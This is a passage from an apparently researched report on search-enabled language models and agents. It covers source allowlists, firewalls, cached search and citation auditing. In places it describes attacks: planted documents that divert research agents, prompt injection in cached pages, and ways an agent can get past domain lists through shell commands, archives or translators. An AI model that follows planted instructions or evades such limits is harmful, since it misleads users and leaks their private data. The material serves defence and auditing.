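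A closed collection is safer mainly because fewer people can add to it. An attacker would have to deceive an editor or gain access to the system to plant an article in the archive that Einarsson and colleagues tested. Other collections are easier to add to. Any employee may be able to save a file to a company's shared drive, and any customer can add text to a support system that indexes incoming email.

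Wikipedia, the usual corpus in early RAG research, is also open to outside editors. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites as sources. A fixed copy of Wikipedia would keep any false claims added this way until its owner removed them.

The owner of a listed collection can find a bad document and delete it. If an agent searches the web instead, the owner can only block the site that hosts the document, and the Pravda network has 150 domains. Queries to an index on the owner's servers also stay on those servers. But once a company gives an agent both web search and access to its internal files, the agent can reveal what the files contain, even though nobody outside the company can search them.

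### Measured defences and their costs

Several defences greatly reduce the damage in tests. Pan and colleagues' best defence repeats the user's original question whenever the agent plans new searches, so a planted document is less likely to divert it. Gurung and colleagues removed names and other identifying terms from queries, and separately trained a model with a penalty for revealing private facts. Cheong and colleagues had another model check each form before submission and clear optional fields containing information that wasn't in the user's summary.

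| Defence | Harm without it | Harm with it | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original question (Pan and colleagues) | 38.5% | 18.3% | Report quality rose from 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Retrieving more documents (Pan and colleagues) | 38.5% | 23.9% | Report quality barely changed |
| Removing terms seen in private files (Gurung and colleagues) | 34.0% | 11.6% | Complete answers barely changed |
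| Removing every named entity (Gurung and colleagues) | 34.0% | 3.8% | Complete answers fell from 48.7% to 42.5% |
| Training with a privacy penalty (Gurung and colleagues) | 34.0% | 6.5% | Complete answers rose from 48.7% to 58.1% |
| Checking forms before submission (Cheong and colleagues) | 32.4% | 1.2% | Task success stayed at 65% |

The harm figures measure different things, so they show the effect of each defence but can't be used to rank the defences. The figures from Pan and colleagues cover only ten questions, and they measure the quality gain against reports that planted documents had already damaged, so the defence may not improve clean reports. An attacker who knows about the defence could write documents that closely match the original question.

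The privacy penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, from the 59.3% complete answers that the same model gave when trained without it. The penalty protected private facts better than it hid the research topic. When Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the observer, it recovered private information in 14.3% of runs by the model trained with the penalty and identified the subject of the research in 75.7%.

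Telling an agent to be careful is easier but less reliable. A privacy warning cut leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B-IT but left StepFun-3.5-Flash at about 40%. In *GapLeak*, strict instructions about which sources and fields to use raised the share of runs that succeeded without unauthorised disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%, but overall task success fell to about 30%. Zhu and colleagues found that telling agents to verify evidence reduced false conclusions but didn't eliminate them. Having a second agent check the finished report didn't eliminate them either, though that agent had to search the same material, including the misleading document.

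Withholding irrelevant information can protect privacy and improve results. When Roh and colleagues removed unnecessary personal details from requests before the agent saw them, task success rose by up to 17.9%. Visiting fewer domains or adding decoy traffic made the attack by Jeong and colleagues 29% less effective on average, with little effect on research quality. Allowlists and stored copies of pages can also reduce exposure but limit what an agent can find.

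The form check in *GapLeak* acts only after the agent has read the private sources. It also can't remove sensitive text from a required field without making the form invalid, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put an employer's name and a job title in such a field.

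## Limiting a model to chosen websites and sources

An owner who wants a model to search more than a closed collection, but not the whole web, can limit it to an allowlist of domains. A domain is the part of a web address that identifies a site, such as who.int. A blocklist instead contains sites that the model may not use.

The owner can limit a model to chosen sources by asking for this in the prompt, adding an operator to the search query, setting a filter in the search tool, setting a rule for the whole organisation, or blocking network access to other sites. Enforcement generally gets stronger in that order because it depends less on whether the model follows instructions. But a model may have several ways to reach the web, and even a strong restriction may cover only one of them.

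### Asking in the prompt

Einarsson and colleagues tested the weakest kind of restriction in an experiment separate from their main comparison. The prompt for the Icelandic service's web mode asked the model to prefer 97 domains, mostly those of EU institutions, governments, statistics offices and international organisations. In April 2026 the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer the 287 questions with and without this part of the prompt.

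| | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Completed answers | 275 | 274 |
| Citations | 1,183 | 1,330 |
| Share of citations to listed domains | 21% | 12% |
| Citations of the news site Vísir | 107 | 121 |
| Citations of the public broadcaster RÚV | 50 | 50 |

The list nearly doubled the share of citations to listed domains, but about four in five citations were still to other domains. The average answer cited about 0.9 listed pages, up from 0.6, and 3.4 other pages, down from 4.3.

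These other citations may have been consistent with the prompt, which allowed other reputable sources for material that the listed sites didn't cover. Some questions probably had no good answer on those sites. A prompt that prohibited all other sites might have had a larger effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

A simple request can work. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers of agents, includes a test in which the prompt asked the agent to search NASA's website for the reason Mars looks red. The agent had no domain filter, and its answer cited NASA. That was one short task, though, and small failure rates add up over a long run. If a model ignored a source rule for 1% of the pages it opened, the chance of at least one violation in 100 pages would be

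$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) makes a similar argument about security and concludes that code, rather than the model's judgment, should enforce an agent's limits. Vardanyan founded a company that makes such an agent.

Still, a prompt can set conditions that a list of domains can't. The Icelandic prompt let the model use Wikipedia to get oriented but told it to prefer primary sources for citations. It also let the model cite a political party's website for the party's own position, but not as evidence for a fact. A domain filter can only admit or exclude a site, so an owner may want both a prompt and a filter.

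### Same prompt, different outlets

Einarsson and colleagues also compared the experiment's citations with those in their main trial. The service never cited RÚV in the main trial, but the experiment produced 50 citations of RÚV both with and without the list. This difference is too large to be chance, because at the experiment's rate, about 44 of the 1,088 citations in the web answers that reviewers checked in the main trial would have gone to RÚV.

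The political profile of the cited news outlets changed too. For each outlet, the researchers subtracted the share of its audience on the left from the share on the right. In the main trial, the average for the cited outlets was 0.17 to the right of the national population. In the experiment it was −0.01, almost the same as the population's, with or without the list. Útvarp Saga, a radio station that reviewers flagged more often than any other outlet, was cited heavily in the main trial but only 10 times in each condition of the experiment.

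The two sets of answers came from the same model, questions and search plug-in, with nearly the same prompt. They were produced a few days apart, and the researchers collected the citations differently. In the main trial, the model wrote a normal answer with a list of references, and software extracted the links. In the experiment, the model had to fill in a structured list of citations, and the researchers followed any redirect links to the final page.

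The structured format may have led the model to cite different pages, or the two methods may have recorded similar behaviour differently. Either way, a change not meant to restrict sources was associated with a larger shift in news outlets than the list produced. To know whether a restriction works, an owner has to test it in the exact setup users will have.

### Search operators and tool filters

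A search operator is a command inside a query, such as `site:who.int`, which limits results to the World Health Organization's site. If the model adds the operator, the owner relies on it to do so every time, as with an instruction in a prompt. The harness can instead add the operator to every query, so that the model can't leave it out. Google Cloud mentions a `NOT site:` operator next to the setting for blocked domains in its documentation for Claude models, so some tool filters may work this way. An operator has no effect when the model opens a page without searching for it.

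A filter in the search tool lets the owner set the list once, outside the model's control. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to the company's main developer interface, describes lists of up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. The filter also covers subdomains, the separately named parts of a site. The guide's sample request concerns a diabetes drug and allows only five sites, including those of the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, although the allowlist already excludes them.

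Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes similar lists, but a request that uses both kinds returns an error. The developer can also cap the number of searches in a turn. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. The cap limits how much the model can read, but it doesn't affect which sites the results come from.

In August 2026 Amazon's cloud company, AWS, added domain filters to AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes two kinds of list, each with up to 100 domains. An agent can include its own lists and a range of publication dates in each search, and an administrator can set an allowlist at the gateway that all searches pass through.

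An agent's own list restricts nothing if the agent can change it, so the rule for combining the lists is important. According to the technology vendor WiLine, a site must be on both allowlists, and a site on either blocklist is excluded. If A stands for an allowlist and B for a blocklist, the searchable sites are

$$(A_{\text{admin}} \cap A_{\text{agent}}) \setminus (B_{\text{admin}} \cup B_{\text{agent}})$$

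An agent can narrow an administrator's list of allowed sites but can't add to it. If the administrator allows who.int and cdc.gov, and the agent asks for cdc.gov and reddit.com, the agent can search only cdc.gov because it is the only site on both lists.

A filter can also leave the model with very little to read. Amani and colleagues found that assistants receive only a few pages per query even without one. If a search engine applies the allowlist before it selects results, every result can come from an allowed site. If it removes other sites afterwards, few results may remain. If each of ten results has an independent 12% chance of coming from a listed site, the chance that none remain is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides don't specify whether their tools filter before or after selecting results.

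Allowing a site also doesn't mean the search engine has indexed its pages. The site's owner can check by searching for pages known to exist, as the Japanese technology site DevelopersIO did with its own articles in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Web Search Tool* (2026).

### Controls for ordinary users

Users of ChatGPT's deep research can set such limits without writing code. They can restrict a run to listed sites, or have ChatGPT prioritise those sites while still searching the rest of the web, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Einarsson and colleagues suggested letting users choose the domains and noted that few mainstream systems offered this. ChatGPT's deep research had already offered it for several months.

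The list covers only websites. Deep research can also use uploaded files and connected apps, and eligible apps are available to it automatically, so a user who wants a report based on only two websites must also check the apps. Users can change the sources during a run, but a page they remove may already have influenced the research plan.

Google's equivalent for developers was less flexible in early 2026. In *Restrict Deep Research to provided files*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer asked how to limit the Deep Research agent to their own files. Someone replied that the request was reasonable and on the roadmap for the next version. Until then, the developer's only apparent option was to ask the agent in the prompt to use only those files.

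### Searching saved pages

Cached search uses copies of webpages that the provider has already saved. OpenAI's agents have live, cached and disabled search modes. OpenAI notes that asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn on the search tool if the developer hasn't included it.

Cached search mainly restricts what leaves the system. The agent doesn't contact the websites it reads, so they can't learn about the user from its visits. A planted instruction also can't make the agent send private data to an attacker's site through web browsing. The provider still receives the queries. For research that combines the web with private records, OpenAI advises developers to search the two in separate requests.

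OpenAI offers this protection to ordinary users as part of Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting for people at higher risk of attack. In this mode, no live browsing requests leave the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode is available on free and paid plans but turns off deep research and agent mode.

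A saved page can still be false or hostile. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a prompt injection could appear in cached content and affect an answer. Saved pages can also be out of date. For example, a copy of an Icelandic news page saved before 28 May 2026 would not show that parliament approved the referendum that day.

### Settings for a whole organisation

An administrator can restrict search for everyone in an organisation, including developers who never set a filter. On Anthropic's platform, administrators can limit which domains a model can search or turn web search off.

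Google Cloud turns web search for Claude models off by default in projects that belong to an organisation. An administrator can allow it for all Claude models or for particular ones. For some model versions, organisations had to set this permission before 2 December 2026 to keep using web search. The setting doesn't control which sites a model can reach, so developers still have to set domain filters in their requests.

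Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, has separate permissions for searching, opening a page, and reaching the external web. Searches use Amazon's own index, and page requests use its cache unless the owner has granted external access. AWS's *Web Search* describes live retrieval as a possible future feature, while AWS's *Identity and access management for Web Search* describes it as available when a page isn't in the cache.

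The permissions to search and to open pages apply to the whole web, so an administrator can't use them to allow one site and exclude another. AWS warns that letting a model open pages but not search doesn't confine it to supplied links, because the model can also produce addresses from its own knowledge and open those.

AWS's general guide says that a model whose request is refused reports that it couldn't reach the external web, but the permissions guide warns that the answer may not mention the refusal. The model may continue with what it already has, including what it learned in training.

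### Blocking network access

A network firewall can stop an agent from connecting to any site that isn't on a list, whichever tool the agent uses. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes one built for agents. A firewall is useful because many agents have tools besides search. Anthropic's *Tools* lists a command shell alongside web search and page fetching in the standard toolset for its hosted agents, but the domain lists apply only to the two web tools. If the agent's environment has open internet access, a shell command could download a page from a site those lists block. An owner can prevent this by turning off the shell or restricting the environment's network access.

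Firewalls usually can't distinguish between pages on the same site. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name in readable form, so the AWS firewall can check that name without decrypting anything. The rest of the address is encrypted. To apply a rule to particular pages, the firewall must therefore decrypt the traffic, which is more intrusive and harder to set up. AWS describes filtering by site name as only the first layer of defence for agents.

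The firewall also cannot detect searches that run on another company's servers. Anthropic explains that in the version of Claude's desktop app that leaves searches to an outside model provider, the organisation's network allowlist controls only which pages the app can fetch. The firewall can detect only a connection to the provider, which it has to allow for the model to work, and the search results arrive through that connection.

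Google Cloud closes this gap by rejecting any Claude request that uses web search if it comes from a project inside one of Google's protected network perimeters.

An agent can get around the list through an allowed site. Web archives and translation services display pages from other sites, so an agent that can reach one of them may be able to read much of the web.

### Do the filters hold?

There seems to be no published independent test of how often a tool's domain filter lets through sites it should exclude. A filter in code should be far more reliable than a prompt asking the model to use only certain sites, but that is an inference from how the tools work.

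The providers' own documentation does describe several cases where a restriction fails or does less than an owner might expect:

| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cached-only search in OpenAI's older search tool | The tool ignores the setting and searches the live web |
| A section of a site, such as example.com/blog, in Anthropic's list for page fetching | The entry never matches, because fetching checks only the domain |
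| An AWS policy for external web search labelled "ReadOnly" | It grants the same access as the "FullAccess" policy |

In the second case, described in Anthropic's *Server tools*, the entry admits no pages if it is in an allowlist. If it is in a blocklist, the model could still open the pages that the owner meant to exclude. The same entry works as intended for search.

An owner can test a filter by comparing the pages a model consulted with the allowlist. OpenAI's tool can return the addresses of all the pages consulted, including those the answer doesn't cite. If a test finds no violations in n independent pages, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean pages would suggest a rate under 1%. Pages from the same run aren't independent, so a test should include many different questions. OpenAI's list of sources can also include live sports, weather and finance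 feeds, and the guide doesn't explain whether an allowlist removes them.

### Why a website is a coarse unit

Even a perfect domain filter treats a whole site as one source, which is a problem for sites like Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site. In the national survey that Einarsson and colleagues used, 61% of the public rated Vísir politically independent, yet reviewers flagged its pages eight times. Some flags were for irrelevance, but every flag for untrustworthiness was for an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public, not the newsroom's own work.

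Vísir keeps these opinion pieces in a clearly separate section, but a domain filter can only allow or block the whole site, so keeping its useful news means admitting the opinion pieces too. An owner using Anthropic's search filter could name a section of the site, but only if Vísir's web addresses distinguish opinion from news. Outsiders can also publish contributed articles on an allowed site, so an allowlist of reputable outlets doesn't fully prevent planted claims.

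Citations of other sites also got mixed reviews. Reviewers flagged 10% of the citations of esbvaktin.is, the fact-checking site that supplied the list of trusted domains, and 27% of the citations of a broadcaster with a declared anti-EU position.

Domain names don't always match what an owner thinks of as a source. In Anthropic's filter, an entry for example.com includes all its subdomains, while an entry for docs.example.com includes only that part of the site. The Icelandic list includes doi.org, which hosts no articles but forwards readers to the sites of thousands of publishers. That entry would admit all of those publishers if a strict filter checked only the first address, but none of them if it checked the final address.

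Pages on an allowed site can also change after the owner approves the site. One Icelandic reviewer flagged a news article partly because its publisher had already corrected false statements in it. A model that read the article before the correction, or an old cached copy afterward, could have repeated those statements.

Limiting a model to certain sites does not affect the knowledge it gained in training, which is probably the source of most claims that no search result supports. A narrower list of sites could increase the share of such claims if the model fills gaps in the search results from memory.

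### Lost coverage and editorial power

The main practical objection to an allowlist is that it can exclude the pages that answer the question. Enforcing the Icelandic list would have excluded RÚV, Vísir and the other main Icelandic-language news sites, though the questions came from a live Icelandic debate. In the condition without the list, Vísir and RÚV together received 171 citations, slightly more than all 97 listed domains combined. A model confined to the list might have found the same facts in official documents, but it would have had trouble answering questions about what Icelanders were arguing.

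A short list can work well when it fits the questions, as it did in the neurology trial. An owner could test whether a list fits by running the same questions with no list, with the list in the prompt, and with the list as a strict filter, then having experts grade the answers. The Icelandic experiment included the first two conditions, but experts didn't review its answers.

The second objection, from Einarsson and colleagues, is that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body and in tension with open access to information. Their own list illustrates the concern. It came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with the help of language models. The prompt told the model to avoid using advocacy groups as evidence for facts, but the list included the Irish branch of the European Movement among its reputable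 news outlets. Reviewers flagged an article from the European Movement as partisan.

AWS's firewall offers ready-made categories of sites, such as social networking and gambling, and updates them automatically. This saves work, but it lets AWS decide which sites belong in each category, and the set of blocked sites can change without the owner's involvement.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including showing readers where information came from, having independent experts label sources, and letting users choose the domains. User choice avoids giving one institution control over everyone's sources, though people may choose sites that match their existing views.

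Search providers already edit the open web, usually by rules they don't publish, which weakens the objection that an allowlist gives an institution editorial power. An institution can at least publish its allowlist, explain each entry and let people challenge it. The objection is strongest when the list is secret, or when a public body keeps a list on a contested political question without outside review.

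### Which powers the owner regains

The table covers three of the four powers that the owner of a fixed pipeline has. The fourth is seeing the passages the model received. None of these restrictions restores it, because what the owner can see depends on the records that the search tool provides.

| Restriction | List what is searchable | Replace or delete material | Rerun on the same material |
|---|---|---|---|
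| Request in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Search operator in every query | Sites, but not pages | Can exclude whole sites | No |
| Allowlist in the search tool | Sites, but not pages | Can exclude whole sites and sometimes sections | No |
| Cached search | No | No | Only while the provider's copies and index stay the same |
| Network allowlist | Sites that the agent's own environment can reach | Can exclude whole sites | No |

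A blocklist restores less of an owner's control over sources than an allowlist does. The owner can exclude known bad sites, but the model can still search the rest of the web, including sites created after the blocklist was written.

Organisation-wide settings can make any of these restrictions harder to bypass, but an organisation-wide allowlist still lists sites rather than pages. Turning off web search restores all three powers in the table only if the owner also gives the model a collection to search and blocks its other access to the web.

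An allowlist comes closest to a true knowledge boundary when its owner runs every site on it. The owner can then list the pages, correct an error or remove an article at its source. But the search provider may keep returning an old copy until it updates its index.

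## What a search leaves for an auditor to check

A domain allowlist limits where a model can search, but it doesn't show what the model found or how it used the material. An auditor, who may be the system's owner, a regulator or an outside researcher, has to work that out from the answer and any records of the search. Four questions can come up in an audit, and each needs a different record.

| Question | Record that answers it |
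|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | The page's address |
| Does the page support the claim? | The claim, and the page's text as the model received it |
| What else did the model read? | Every search result and opened page, with its text |
| Why did the model search there? | Each query, with the results and reasoning that came before it |

Any reader can check whether a page exists by opening its address. A dead link doesn't prove that the model invented the page, because the publisher may have moved or deleted it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore instructs its automatic judge not to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

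Answering the other three questions takes records that readers usually don't have. The owner of a fixed pipeline can keep all those records, because the owner runs the search and stores the documents. Even the reason for a search is simple, since a fixed procedure turned the user's question into the query.

The auditor then has to connect the records to the answer. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main effort in checking a research report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, rather than reading. It proposes measuring how many claims have a traceable source, whether those sources support the claims, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much work an audit takes.

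### What developers receive

OpenAI's and Anthropic's web search tools give developers a record of the search along with the answer. The two companies' guides describe different records.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually included | Included by default |
| Addresses of pages the answer doesn't cite | On request | Included by default |
| Text of the search results | Documented only for images | Encrypted |
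| Excerpt with each citation | None | Up to 150 characters |

OpenAI also records when a reasoning model opens a page or looks for text within it. Each citation gives the page's address and title and marks the part of the answer it belongs to. These details help an auditor follow the model from page to page, but the auditor has to open the source to check a claim.

Anthropic's excerpts make a quick check easier, though at 150 characters they hold only about 25 words. The sample response in Anthropic's guide gives the date and town of the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth and cites Wikipedia. The excerpt confirms the date but ends without giving the town.

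Anthropic's tool also returns an error code when a search fails and an empty list when a search finds nothing. A developer can therefore tell a technical fault from a gap in the sources, but a user who sees only the answer often can't.

### Encrypted results and filtering by code

The text of each Anthropic search result reaches the developer encrypted, so the developer can store the evidence but can't read it. To continue the conversation, the developer must send the text back unchanged, and Anthropic decrypts it so the model can read it again. An auditor can download the same pages, but they may have changed since the search, and the download doesn't show which parts the model received.

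Versions of the tool dated February 2026 or later add a second gap. By default, the model writes and runs a short program that filters the search results, and it reads only the program's output. This saves tokens when a search returns a lot of irrelevant text, but the list of results no longer shows what the model read.

Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue in a table and corrects the figure in a footnote. A program that keeps only lines containing the word "revenue" could drop the footnote. The search record would still list the report, so an auditor might conclude that the model had read the correction and ignored it.

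The response normally includes the code tool's output and marks which run of the program made each search. The version dated March 2026 lets developers shorten responses by leaving out both the queries and the results of searches that the model ran from code. A developer who expects an audit should keep the default setting or have the model call the search tool directly. With direct calls, every result goes into the model's context, although the developer's copy is still encrypted.

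OpenAI's source list has a similar weakness. A developer can choose a low, medium or high amount of search text for the model to read, but OpenAI says the setting doesn't fix an exact number of tokens. So if the list includes a long page's address, an auditor can't tell from it whether the model read the whole page or one paragraph.

### Does the page support the claim?

In an early test of AI search in 2025, the Tow Center compared eight search engines and judged them all bad at citing news, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

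Later that year, Venkit, Zhou and Laban (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, introduced an audit with eight measures of an answer's text, sources and citations. It splits an answer into statements and builds two tables, one of which statements cite which sources and one of which sources support which statements. Let C_ij be 1 if statement i cites source j, and let S_ij be 1 if source j supports statement i. The share of citations that are correct is then

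$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

Suppose an answer makes three statements and uses two sources, A and B. The first statement cites A, which supports it. The second cites A, but only B supports it. The third cites B, but neither source supports it. Only the first citation is correct. The tables also show that the second statement should cite B, and that the third needs new evidence or should be removed.

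Venkit and colleagues audited systems that included products from OpenAI, Perplexity and You.com, and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80%. The deep-research modes were less overconfident, and some cited sources thoroughly. But they still gave one-sided answers to questions about debates, and many of their statements had no support. The systems date from 2025, so the percentages may not describe current products.

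A report can also have a high citation score while leaving some claims uncited. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) therefore reports two figures: the percentage of cited claims that their sources support, and the percentage of all claims that cited sources support. If a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 40, and those sources support 36, the first figure is 90% and the second is 36%. Some of the 60 uncited claims may be based on pages that the model read but did not cite.

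The test behind these figures downloads each cited page again and has a small model summarise it before another model judges the claim. This makes the check cheaper, but the judge reads a summary of the current page rather than what the agent read.

Ramchandani, Subbiah and Feld automate more of the work with software that extracts a report's citations and checks whether each source is accessible, relevant and consistent with the text. A citation may pass all these checks and still lead to a poor source. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) leaves out a common score for citation support, noting that the score doesn't establish a source's authority or the truth of every claim. The Icelandic reviewers made the same distinction when they flagged opinion columns.

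*CompareDR* has its judge assess the citation and the fact separately. A bad citation still counts as bad when other sources show that the claim is true. This matters to an auditor because a true claim with a bad citation suggests that the model relied on memory or lost track of where it had read the claim.

### CLAIMPROBE and the errors that quality scores miss

Researchers often grade long reports with rubrics, but a report can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still contain false or wrongly cited sentences. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that when a checker judges a whole response at once, the correct text around an error makes the error hard to detect.

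The usual solution is to split the text into claims and check each one. For example, "The company, founded in 1998, doubled its revenue last year" contains a claim about the founding date and another about revenue, and a source may support only one. If the model that splits the text rewords a claim, it may accidentally correct an error and so hide it. *Decomposed Entailment* therefore prompts its model to copy each claim word for word.

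*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) applies this approach to deep-research systems with an audit called CLAIMPROBE, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. The audit measures hallucination (claims the evidence doesn't support), misattribution (claims credited to the wrong source), how well the report handles its citations, and how many of the necessary facts it includes.

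CLAIMPROBE showed that strong systems can leave out key evidence and misattribute claims even when their rubric scores stay stable, so an owner who tracked only those scores would miss the errors. Omissions are especially hard to find by reading a report because there is no sentence to check. The auditor has to compare the report with what the search returned.

The same study introduces CLAIMWRITER, a different way of writing reports. It first extracts facts from the sources and assigns them to an outline based on the user's question. It then drafts each section from claims that are still linked to their sources. In the study, CLAIMWRITER replaced the report writers in three existing research systems, and nothing else in those systems changed.

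Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 (62% to 78%), and the share of necessary facts in the reports rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed about the same. Only the writer changed, so most of these errors could have been avoided without better searching.

Part of the improvement may come from how well CLAIMWRITER fits the audit. Both treat a report as a set of claims linked to sources, so a differently designed audit might find a smaller gain. CLAIMPROBE also checks whether claims match the retrieved evidence, not whether they are true, so a report that accurately repeated one of the planted documents in the *FORGE* experiments would pass.

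The links between claims and sources also let CLAIMWRITER revise the affected parts of a report when a source changes, instead of rewriting the whole report. If a hospital changed the dose in a guideline, for example, CLAIMWRITER could replace the old dose in reports that had used it. Of the update methods that Wu compares, CLAIMWRITER carried the most changed facts into the revised reports and was also more cost-effective. It may still miss some changes, so an owner would need to check the revised report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* describes other research agents as unreliable when they revise a report over several turns.

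A finance benchmark supports the finding that rubrics miss factual errors. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) graded research systems on 230 questions, first with a rubric alone and then with deductions for hallucinated claims. A claim counted as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's trajectory supported it and outside evidence refuted it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the result. Neighbouring places may not differ significantly.

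### How reliable are the checkers?

Most of these audits rely on a language model to judge each claim, and the model makes mistakes too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a system that answers questions about heart treatment. An automatic checker flagged 141 to 157 claims in each version as hallucinations. In the version where the checker did best, a later audit confirmed only 78 of 154 flags, or 51%. The checker also missed some hallucinations, catching 47 of the 59 cases in that version.

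Human experts also make mistakes when they judge a claim in one pass. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists working without help judged claims from research reports correctly 60.8% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after further rounds of reviewing and revising earlier judgments. The study's automatic checker reached 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, 14.3 points above the best earlier deep-research checker. An auditor could use such a tool to find suspicious claims, then have experts examine the evidence for each one.

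An auditor who splits a report into small claims and checks each for a source can also miss an error in how the report combines them. One source might report that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. A report that concludes that the drug prevents strokes goes beyond both, though each part has a source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) studies such claims. Its judge considers all the relevant evidence together and rates how much repair a claim needs, from 1 for none to 5 for replacement.

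### ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer interface

Outside researchers often test models through an API because a program can send it thousands of prompts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, examined whether OpenAI's API can stand in for ChatGPT. They sent ChatGPT 80 questions from real users, half in English and half in Chinese, and recorded the data its servers streamed to their browsers. The data contained the pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited and, in most cases, its search queries.

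The researchers ran each question in ChatGPT 20 times with GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant. Within three days of collecting each question's ChatGPT data, they also ran it 20 times through the API with each comparable model and collected up to five pages of Google results. They then counted how many of the pages and websites ChatGPT cited also appeared in the API and Google results.

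| Where they looked | Pages, GPT-5.3 | Websites, GPT-5.3 | Pages, GPT-5.5 | Websites, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% | 26.1% | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| API citations | 12.3% | 23.3% | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| All sources listed by the API | 22.9% | 38.3% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| API sources and Google combined | 28.3% | 50.3% | 26.2% | 48.7% |

Even the API's full source lists, pooled over 20 runs, contained fewer than a quarter of the pages that ChatGPT cited. The overlap was greater for websites than for individual pages because the two systems often cited different pages from the same site.

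These percentages cover more than the links a user would see. ChatGPT attaches supporting pages to some of its references, and Jiang and colleagues counted those pages as cited even when the app didn't display them separately. The match for visible links alone could be higher or lower.

ChatGPT also retrieves different pages when it is asked the same question again. About four in ten of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. On average, two runs had in common about 30% of all the distinct pages they retrieved between them. At that rate, two runs that each retrieved 25 pages would share 11 or 12.

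Some of the mismatch with the API would therefore appear even if the researchers had compared ChatGPT with itself. They could measure that share by comparing two sets of 20 ChatGPT runs. Without this control, the study shows that the API's citations are a poor substitute for ChatGPT's, but not how much of the gap comes from differences between the two systems. The API runs also had no system prompt, so different instructions may explain part of the gap.

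Other studies found similar gaps. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat interface with an API on questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Only 4% of the pages cited by either were cited by both. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 1,140 mental health prompts to three companies' consumer products and to the same companies' models through their APIs. The products gave 14.0 citations per response and the APIs gave 9.4.

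The gap in *Sources of Truth* was much larger for OpenAI than for the other companies. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 websites, while GPT-5.4 mini cited only 21 through the API. Google's AI Overview cited 468 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 457. Part of OpenAI's gap comes from the choice of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that ran searches for only half of the prompts.

An audit through the API can therefore be valid for products that developers build on it, but the results may not apply to ChatGPT. A regulator who wants to know which sources ChatGPT's users see has to collect answers from ChatGPT, repeat each question and report websites as well as individual pages. Donated conversations, like those Amani and colleagues collected, are another way to get these answers. If the two systems cite different pages, that doesn't show that either cites less accurately, since both pages can support the same claim.

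Testing the app directly also has problems. The search queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 runs with GPT-5.3. In two sessions, ChatGPT switched to another model without notice, after 14 successful runs in one and 16 in the other. An auditor who didn't check the model name in each response would have mixed two models' results. The method also depends on data that OpenAI sends to the browser for its own purposes, so a change to the app could end the audit.

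### Are agents easier to inspect than fixed pipelines?

Some evidence suggests that search agents are easier to inspect than fixed pipelines, because an agent's trajectory records each step. A fixed pipeline usually has only one search to examine. An agent's trajectory can show that it found the right document on its third search, misread it and then spent ten more searches on the wrong person. Liu and Zhu used such records to separate agents that never found the evidence from those that found it and still answered incorrectly.

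*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) extends this kind of audit to the agent's plan, searches and summaries. It checks each action and claim for errors, and looks for restrictions the agent neglected and important information it left out. If a user asked for studies of children only and the summary didn't mention the patients' ages, a reader of the finished report could easily miss that the agent had ignored the restriction.

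An auditor can also learn from the queries. In the runs with recorded queries, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 never searched for a user's question exactly as written. For questions in Chinese, more than two-thirds of the runs searched only in English, which could explain a lack of Chinese sources.

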